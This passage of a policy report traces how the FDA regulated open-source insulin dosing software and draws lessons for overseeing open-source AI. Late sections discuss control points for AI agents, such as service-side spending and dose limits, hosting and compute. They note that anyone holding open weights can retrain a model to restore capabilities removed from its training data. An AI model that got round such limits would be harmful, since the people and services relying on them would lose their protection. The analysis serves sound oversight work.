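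The FDA was not giving open-source software special leniency. In its 2019 memorandum on Control-IQ, it expressed similar doubts about participants' education and the small number of serious events, and said it would order a year-long follow-up of at least 1,354 people.

But Tandem had stronger evidence before authorisation. It had randomly assigned 168 people to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without automation, and time in range at the end was 71% with Control-IQ and 59% without it. The trial also exposed two software faults, one of which wrongly suspended insulin for about 45 participants. The researchers paused the trial for each fault until they had fixed it. A study of DIY Loop could not have found new faults in Tidepool's changes, so the FDA had to rely on Tidepool's software tests and usability study to find them.

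### Adding a pump without a new application

Tidepool wanted its app to work with many sensors and pumps, including some that did not yet exist. It therefore submitted two standard operating procedures, SOP-0016 and SOP-0018, which set out in advance how it would test a new device and what results would count as a pass. The procedures covered software, cybersecurity, communication between devices, usability, labelling and training.

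The FDA reviewed these procedures as part of the application. If Tidepool followed them when it added a pump or sensor, it would not need a new 510(k) clearance. If it departed from them, it might. The procedures applied only to connected devices, so they did not give Tidepool permission to rewrite the dosing algorithm. (The FDA now accepts comparable advance plans for changes to AI devices.)

The procedures also barred Tidepool from distributing the app until a pump had met the agreed criteria, and none had when the FDA cleared the app. Tidepool had tested Loop with software simulators and a manufacturer's prototype pump, but its application did not name a commercial pump.

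### The loss of the pump partners

Tidepool had announced partnerships with two pump makers, Insulet and Medtronic, in 2018 and 2019. On the day of the clearance, Tidepool told its supporters that neither would supply a pump for the launch. Medtronic cited changes in its products and said that it and Tidepool had agreed to stop working together. Insulet said it was concentrating on Omnipod 5, its own automated dosing system, which the FDA had cleared a year earlier.

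Medtronic also sold its own dosing systems, so both companies may have had little commercial reason to let someone else's software control their pumps. The FDA's categories allowed, but did not require, a company to combine its pump with another organisation's controller.

Tidepool also needed a pump that the FDA had cleared for use with other organisations' controllers, and being in the interoperable category did not guarantee this. Look (2023), in *The inside scoop on “Third Party Control” for ACE Pumps*, distinguished this third-party interoperability from first-party interoperability, where a pump works only with its manufacturer's own controller.

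Tidepool Loop was the first FDA-cleared controller in its category that did not come from a pump manufacturer. But it had still not gone on sale 14 months later, when the FDA cleared DEKA Loop. The original plan was for patients to download the app from Apple's App Store and pair it with the pump of their choice, but the plan had stalled because there was no pump to pair it with.

### DEKA's million simulated days

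The algorithm instead reached patients through DEKA Research and Development, an engineering company with its own insulin pump. DEKA rewrote the algorithm in another programming language to run inside the pump. The FDA cleared this version, DEKA Loop, in March 2024, with Tidepool Loop as the predicate.

DEKA did not run a new clinical trial. It argued that if its version behaved the same way as Tidepool's, the evidence for one would apply to the other. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how DEKA tested this. Engineers first compared the two programs piece by piece. They then gave both 25 fixed sets of inputs. The recommended boluses matched completely, and the basal rates were 99.97% equivalent. They also tested the programs with a simulated human body in 15 scenarios, each lasting a day, which introduced meals, exercise, inaccurate sensor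 readings and lost signals.

Finally, they generated about a million random days and ran both programs on each one. The results were equivalent on 99.76% of the days. DEKA reviewed each of the roughly 2,400 other days and traced the differences to rounding, because the two versions ran on hardware that handled decimals slightly differently. Such a difference is normally harmless, but occasionally it pushed a number across a fixed threshold. With a safety limit of 75 mg/dL, for instance, Loop can continue dosing if the forecast low is 75.0001 but suspends insulin if it is 74.9999.

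The million simulated days amount to about 2,700 years, while the severe hypoglycaemia figures for the 175 matching participants came from roughly 54 person-years. The simulations are strong evidence that DEKA copied the algorithm faithfully, but a faithful copy also reproduces any flaws in the original. The simulations could not show whether severe hypoglycaemia was more common among adolescents or people on lower incomes. The FDA wrote that the uncertainty about Tidepool Loop applied equally to DEKA Loop.

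It also disclosed that the follow-up study of Tidepool Loop had not begun because nobody was using the product. The agency said it would order a separate study of DEKA Loop. It therefore cleared DEKA Loop on the basis of Tidepool Loop while the doubts it had raised in January 2023 were still unresolved.

### From DEKA Loop to twiist

Sequel Med Tech sells DEKA's pump with the Tidepool Loop algorithm under the name twiist. It went on sale in July 2025, according to *A “twiist” of Fate*, an article on the independent diabetes technology blog Diabettech. That was two and a half years after the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop and almost seven years after Tidepool announced the project.

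Patients no longer have to build anything, and their training is more formal than the online help DIY users relied on. In the training that DEKA tested for the FDA, nurses and diabetes educators took a five-hour course and then taught each patient in person for three hours. DEKA Loop initially worked only with the Dexcom G6 sensor, but the American Diabetes Association now also lists sensors from Abbott and Senseonics as compatible.

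Diabettech put the number of active twiist users at 2,000 to 5,000 in December 2025, though it called the figures speculative. Even the higher figure is well below the 9,000 people who may have been using DIY Loop in early 2020. Comparing twiist's first six months with several years of DIY use is weak evidence of how popular twiist will become, but it does show how long most Loop users were outside the regulated system.

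The pump is due to get a second algorithm alongside Tidepool Loop, which Tidepool had set out to offer on many pumps. In January 2026, Sequel announced a partnership with Diabeloop, whose software requires less information during setup and can manage glucose when a user does not announce a meal. The companies planned to have the combined system ready by the end of 2026 and to launch it in the United States in 2027.

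## What does the case suggest for overseeing open-source AI systems?

The FDA let volunteers keep publishing DIY Loop and regulated the version that one organisation wanted to market. AI regulators could try something similar, and at least two publications have compared the fields directly. Tech4Humanity Lab's *The Machine in the Loop* (2025), a Virginia Tech teaching case, argues that most Loop users do not check the code and could not, so they depend on the developers' skill and good faith. The developers' disclaimers leave the risk with users. A devoted community accepted that, but the lab warns of problems as AI reaches other groups of users and developers.

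Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop* deals with the more immediate problem of people starting to attach language models to open-source dosing systems to count carbohydrates and suggest settings. Neither publication proposes general rules for AI, so the five lessons tested here are inferences from the insulin case.

### Regulate the product and leave published code alone

This was roughly the FDA's practice, although the legal position of people who publish dosing code remained unclear. This practice let volunteers find and fix faults in public for years before any organisation was accountable for the result.

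Diabettech argues that European law makes a similar distinction. Its medical device rules govern people who supply devices to others. On the blog's reading, source code is not yet a device, and whoever compiles it makes one for their own use. A project can include a ready-written chatbot prompt in its code without breaking the rules, but it becomes a manufacturer if it runs an AI advice service for its users, even a free one.

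This approach is harder to defend for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. DIY Loop did nothing until a user had compiled it, found a compatible pump and entered their settings. A downloaded model is much closer to a finished product. Someone who uses it to attack others has no reason to market a product, so a regulator who waits for one may act only after the harm is done.

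One answer is to make an exception for the most capable models, as the European Union's AI Act does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts offering a model for download as placing it on the market. The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions don't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, although the last duty makes little sense once anyone can download the weights. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough measure of danger, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

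The Act comes closer to the FDA's practice for finished systems. *Article 2*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, exempts open-source AI systems unless someone markets them or puts them into service for a high-risk use, or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. It also places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

But most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI inside products that must already meet separate safety rules, such as medical devices, the National Law Review gives the date as August 2028. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The EU has therefore started with models and postponed the rules for many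 products, whereas the FDA regulated the product but not the code.

### Let one organisation answer for a fixed version

Tidepool took one version of Loop, tested it and accepted responsibility for complaints and later changes. *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop* (Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) calls the clearance an important precedent because no regulator had previously recognised a dosing app based on a user-designed algorithm as safe and effective. The clearance also narrowed a gap that *Artificial Pancreas Implantables* (2026) identifies in home-built systems, where doctors are responsible for the patient's care but have no authority over the software.

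Few organisations may want to take an open-source system through regulatory review, as Tidepool did. Tidepool had about $8 million in revenue in the year to June 2021, according to MedTech Dive, while the pump maker Tandem had $801 million in 2022. Even with charitable funding, Tidepool had no pump to launch on when the FDA cleared its software.

Getting Tidepool Loop authorized in Europe would probably have been harder still. Downey, Quigley and colleagues (2023), in *Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery*, expect the EU to put open-source dosing apps in its highest risk class. To rely on evidence from an equivalent device, an applicant would need a contract with that device's manufacturer granting access to the full technical documentation, and a competitor has little reason to sign one. In the United States, Tidepool could name Tandem's Control-IQ as its predicate without such a contract.

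Diabettech describes another deterrent, which is that the developers in the best position to monitor safety take on the heaviest duties. If users paste their data into a chatbot, or connect an app to a model through their own account, the app's developers never learn what the model recommended. Developers who host the service can keep the model on a fixed version, record its advice and withdraw the model when something goes wrong. But hosting also makes them manufacturers and legally responsible for their users' health data.

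Regulators could reduce that penalty. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes that the FDA not enforce some of its rules on AI health software in return for greater transparency. Tidepool might have welcomed this, since it published the minutes of its FDA meetings. The proposal would not address developers who prefer to remain anonymous.

### Set requirements for each component

Once the FDA had separate categories for sensors, pumps and controllers, an organisation that made only software could apply for clearance. Giron (2026), in *From DIY to FDA*, partly credits the patient movement with pushing the agency in this direction.

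Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that AI, too, is a stack of components, from computing power to labour, and that different parties control them. They want policymakers to consider how open each component should be rather than make a single choice between "open" and "closed". Regulators could likewise set separate requirements for a model, the software that connects it to tools, and the services it acts on.

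However, components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. The parts of an insulin system exchange little information, mainly glucose readings and dose commands. An AI agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks using other software, exchanges open-ended text and commands with whatever it connects to, so no tester can try every combination.

Component rules are still useful if the part that acts enforces its own limits. Diabettech advises developers never to give a language model any control over the maximum basal rate and maximum bolus, because these limits offer no protection if the model can propose higher ones. For an agent that makes payments, a bank could similarly enforce a spending limit that no instruction to the agent can change. The bank would have to limit total spending as well as each payment. OpenAPS's designers faced the same problem with pumps that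 capped each bolus but not how often a program could repeat it.

### Approve future changes in advance

The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This approach suits a pump better than a model whose developer regularly retrains it. Setting procedures in advance, as Tidepool did for adding pumps, is one way to handle such changes. The FDA now has a general version of this method for AI, called a predetermined change control plan.

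A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining a model on more data of the same kind or supporting a new make of sensor may qualify. The device must keep its intended use. The agency will consider updates that the software makes automatically, preferably within fixed boundaries. A significant departure from the plan probably requires a new application.

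The FDA has already applied the approach to insulin dosing. On 19 December 2025 it cleared DBLG2, an Android app from the French company Diabeloop, with Tidepool Loop as its predicate, and authorised a change control plan for it. DBLG2 includes a module that learns from a patient's glucose and insulin history and adjusts how the algorithm handles meals, corrections and basal insulin. Users can set its glucose target only between 100 and 130 mg/dL. The public documents don't list the changes that the plan covers, so it is unclear how far the company can alter the learning module. But the clearance shows that software that adapts to its user can use Tidepool Loop as a predicate.

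Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 (16.7%). Finding 28 plans in 2024 is consistent with finding 43 over the three years, so much of the difference in share probably comes from which devices the researchers counted as AI.

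A plan of this kind would be much less useful for a general-purpose model. Its developer cannot list in advance everything a new version will be able to do, and anyone who downloads the weights can make changes the developer never planned. A plan is more likely to work for an organisation that uses the model for one defined task. A hospital that used it to summarise patient records, for instance, could stay on one version and specify the tests that any replacement had to pass.

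The AI Act has a comparable provision for high-risk systems. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a provider can describe future changes during its first assessment and avoid a new assessment for each change. The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be.

### Accept evidence from unapproved use

Tidepool's clinical evidence came from users of DIY Loop. Regulators of open-source AI could also learn from existing users, who encounter situations that a developer might never think to test.

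A similar study of an AI system would share the Loop study's weaknesses, including unusually well-educated volunteers and missing data from people who dropped out. AI adds another weakness, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. The blogger behind Diabettech tested this with an app that turned a user's records into a file for a chatbot and checked the chatbot's answer before displaying it. He ran the process 490 times across 11 models, always with his own data. The models nearly always quoted his figures correctly, but their recommendations varied widely.

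One model proposed 14 different values for his insulin sensitivity, from 30 to 180 mg/dL per unit, when his actual setting was 56. With glucose forecast to end 80 mg/dL above target, Loop's formula would give these corrections:

| Sensitivity setting | Calculation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 ÷ 30 | 2.7 units |
| 56 (his own) | 80 ÷ 56 | 1.4 units |
| 180 | 80 ÷ 180 | 0.4 units |

An ordinary user would have seen only one of the 14 values and had no reason to suspect the others. The test used one person's records, so it cannot show how often such advice would cause harm, but it led the developer to withdraw the app and refund subscribers.

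Reports of good experiences are therefore weak evidence for a system like this. A regulator would need logs from many users and repeated tests on the same inputs. Repeated tests are cheap, since the whole experiment cost about £150.

Follow-up after release is also difficult. The FDA's planned study of Tidepool Loop could not begin while nobody was using the product. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, explains that the FDA's database of adverse event reports cannot capture a gradual decline in an AI system's accuracy because such a decline does not count as a reportable event. Regulators could require regular performance measurements by a set deadline, and permission to sell would lapse if the developer missed it.

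Later applicants may also bring stronger evidence than the first one did. Diabeloop submitted six prospective trials with 16,919 patient-weeks of use and reported that Tidepool's application had 4,550.

### Where insulin software differs from a general AI agent

All five lessons depend to some extent on features of insulin dosing that general AI agents don't share. A faulty version of Loop mostly endangers the person who chose to install it. Parents choosing for a child are an important exception, but they have strong reasons to be careful and can watch the result. An AI agent can delete a stranger's files or send a stranger's money to the wrong account, and those people never agreed to the risk. Some users of AI agents will also want to cause harm. The designers of OpenAPS worried about bugs and lost signals, and anyone who defeated its limits would mostly have hurt themselves.

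Loop and OpenAPS also follow rules that people can read. If the software cuts someone's basal rate, a programmer can find the function responsible. Most users can't do this, as Tech4Humanity Lab points out, but they benefit from those who can. Publishing an AI model's weights lets outsiders test and alter the model, but they can't read billions of numbers the way they can read a dosing rule. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) dispute the idea that open weights are a cure-all for accountability.

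A program that people can read can make an opaque one, such as a language model, safer to use. According to Diabettech, the best use of a language model in a dosing system is to explain what the dosing algorithm has already done. The algorithm records the reasons for its decisions, so software can check the model's explanation against them, and the model cannot change a dose.

Diabetes specialists also broadly agree on how to measure success. In October 2026 Brynn Marks and colleagues published a consensus on fully closed-loop systems, which must work without users announcing meals or exercise. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that the consensus sets the same standards for every technology, including AI. Glucose must be below 54 mg/dL for less than 1% of the time, and between 70 and 140 mg/dL for more than 50% of the time in the lowest class of system, 70% in the middle class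 and 90% in the highest. Patients' reports of distress and quality of life count equally.

These standards make it possible to judge a neural network without reading it, and some neural-network dosing systems are already in late-stage trials. The standards are less useful for detecting rare failures, because a system could meet every required average and still occasionally give a dangerous dose. For a general agent, even averages are hard to define, because no single score covers writing software, booking travel and answering medical questions.

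Finally, Loop can deliver insulin only through a pump, whose maximum rate and finite reservoir limit what the software can do. An AI agent's possible effects, by contrast, depend on all the systems and tools it can access.

Published code and published model weights cannot be recalled. Loop's developers can release a correction and urge users to install it, and users have good reason to do so. An AI developer can also release a corrected model, but people who want the original for its dangerous abilities will keep their old copy.

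### Who could play the parts of Tidepool and the pump?

The Chinese AI company Moonshot has published the weights of its Kimi models. Because it cannot withdraw weights once they are published, it has to limit misuse before release. It could, for example, remove material about cyberattacks from the training data.

That might make a model worse at hacking, but it is a weaker safeguard than a pump's dose limit, because someone with the weights could train the model on the missing material. The AI Act would rarely treat that person as the provider of a new model. The Commission does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and adding one skill normally takes far less.

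Moonshot could do part of what Tidepool does by documenting each version, testing it and publishing known faults, but it cannot take responsibility for every altered copy. A company that offers the model for a specific purpose is more like Tidepool, because it can choose one version, test it for that purpose and stop supplying it if it fails. These steps would protect the company's customers, but they would not stop other people from downloading the model and misusing it.

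A company that hosts an open-source model could be a point of control, as the pump is in insulin dosing, by monitoring use and closing abusive accounts. But users can avoid this oversight by running the weights themselves. Computing power is a more general point of control, since large models need expensive hardware. However, a cloud provider that sees only how much computing power a customer uses can't distinguish an attack from ordinary work, and smaller models need less computing power.

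Control over the tools an AI agent uses comes closest to what the pump does. Banks, email services and laboratories can verify who is behind an agent and limit its actions, whichever model it runs on. Hacking is the hardest case, because the attacker looks for systems whose owners never granted access. The first home-built loops gained access to old Medtronic pumps in much the same way. Those pumps still enforced their maximum rates after their access controls had failed, which suggests that services should limit what an agent can do even after it gains access.

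### Did tolerance work, or was the setting unusually safe?

One reading is that the FDA's tolerance led to a safer regulated product. Tidepool's application drew on the volunteers' fault records and the users' data, and later applicants built on its clearance. *Artificial Pancreas Implantables* similarly concludes that open-source algorithms can meet safety standards with proper governance. The claim that Tidepool's version is safer rests mainly on the company's testing, training and duty to investigate complaints, since no study has shown that it causes fewer severe lows than DIY Loop. It is also unclear how much sooner patients got automated dosing as a result, because Medtronic was already developing the MiniMed 670G.

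The other reading is that the experiment went well because its setting was unusually safe. Other companies had already built regulated pumps and sensors, and the early users were motivated and mostly well educated. The October 2026 consensus requires trials to enrol representative groups of patients, so that developers cannot rely on highly engaged volunteers.

Both readings can be true, and the second helps identify where a regulator could repeat what the first describes. A general agent with access to other people's computers is a poor candidate, but an open-source system is a reasonable one if it does one job, acts through equipment with its own limits and mostly puts its own users at risk.

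The speed of adoption also matters for oversight. OpenAPS spread slowly at first, partly because each user had to build the system, so the FDA could watch while few people were at risk. An open-weight model may spread faster, because thousands of people can download it on the day of its release.
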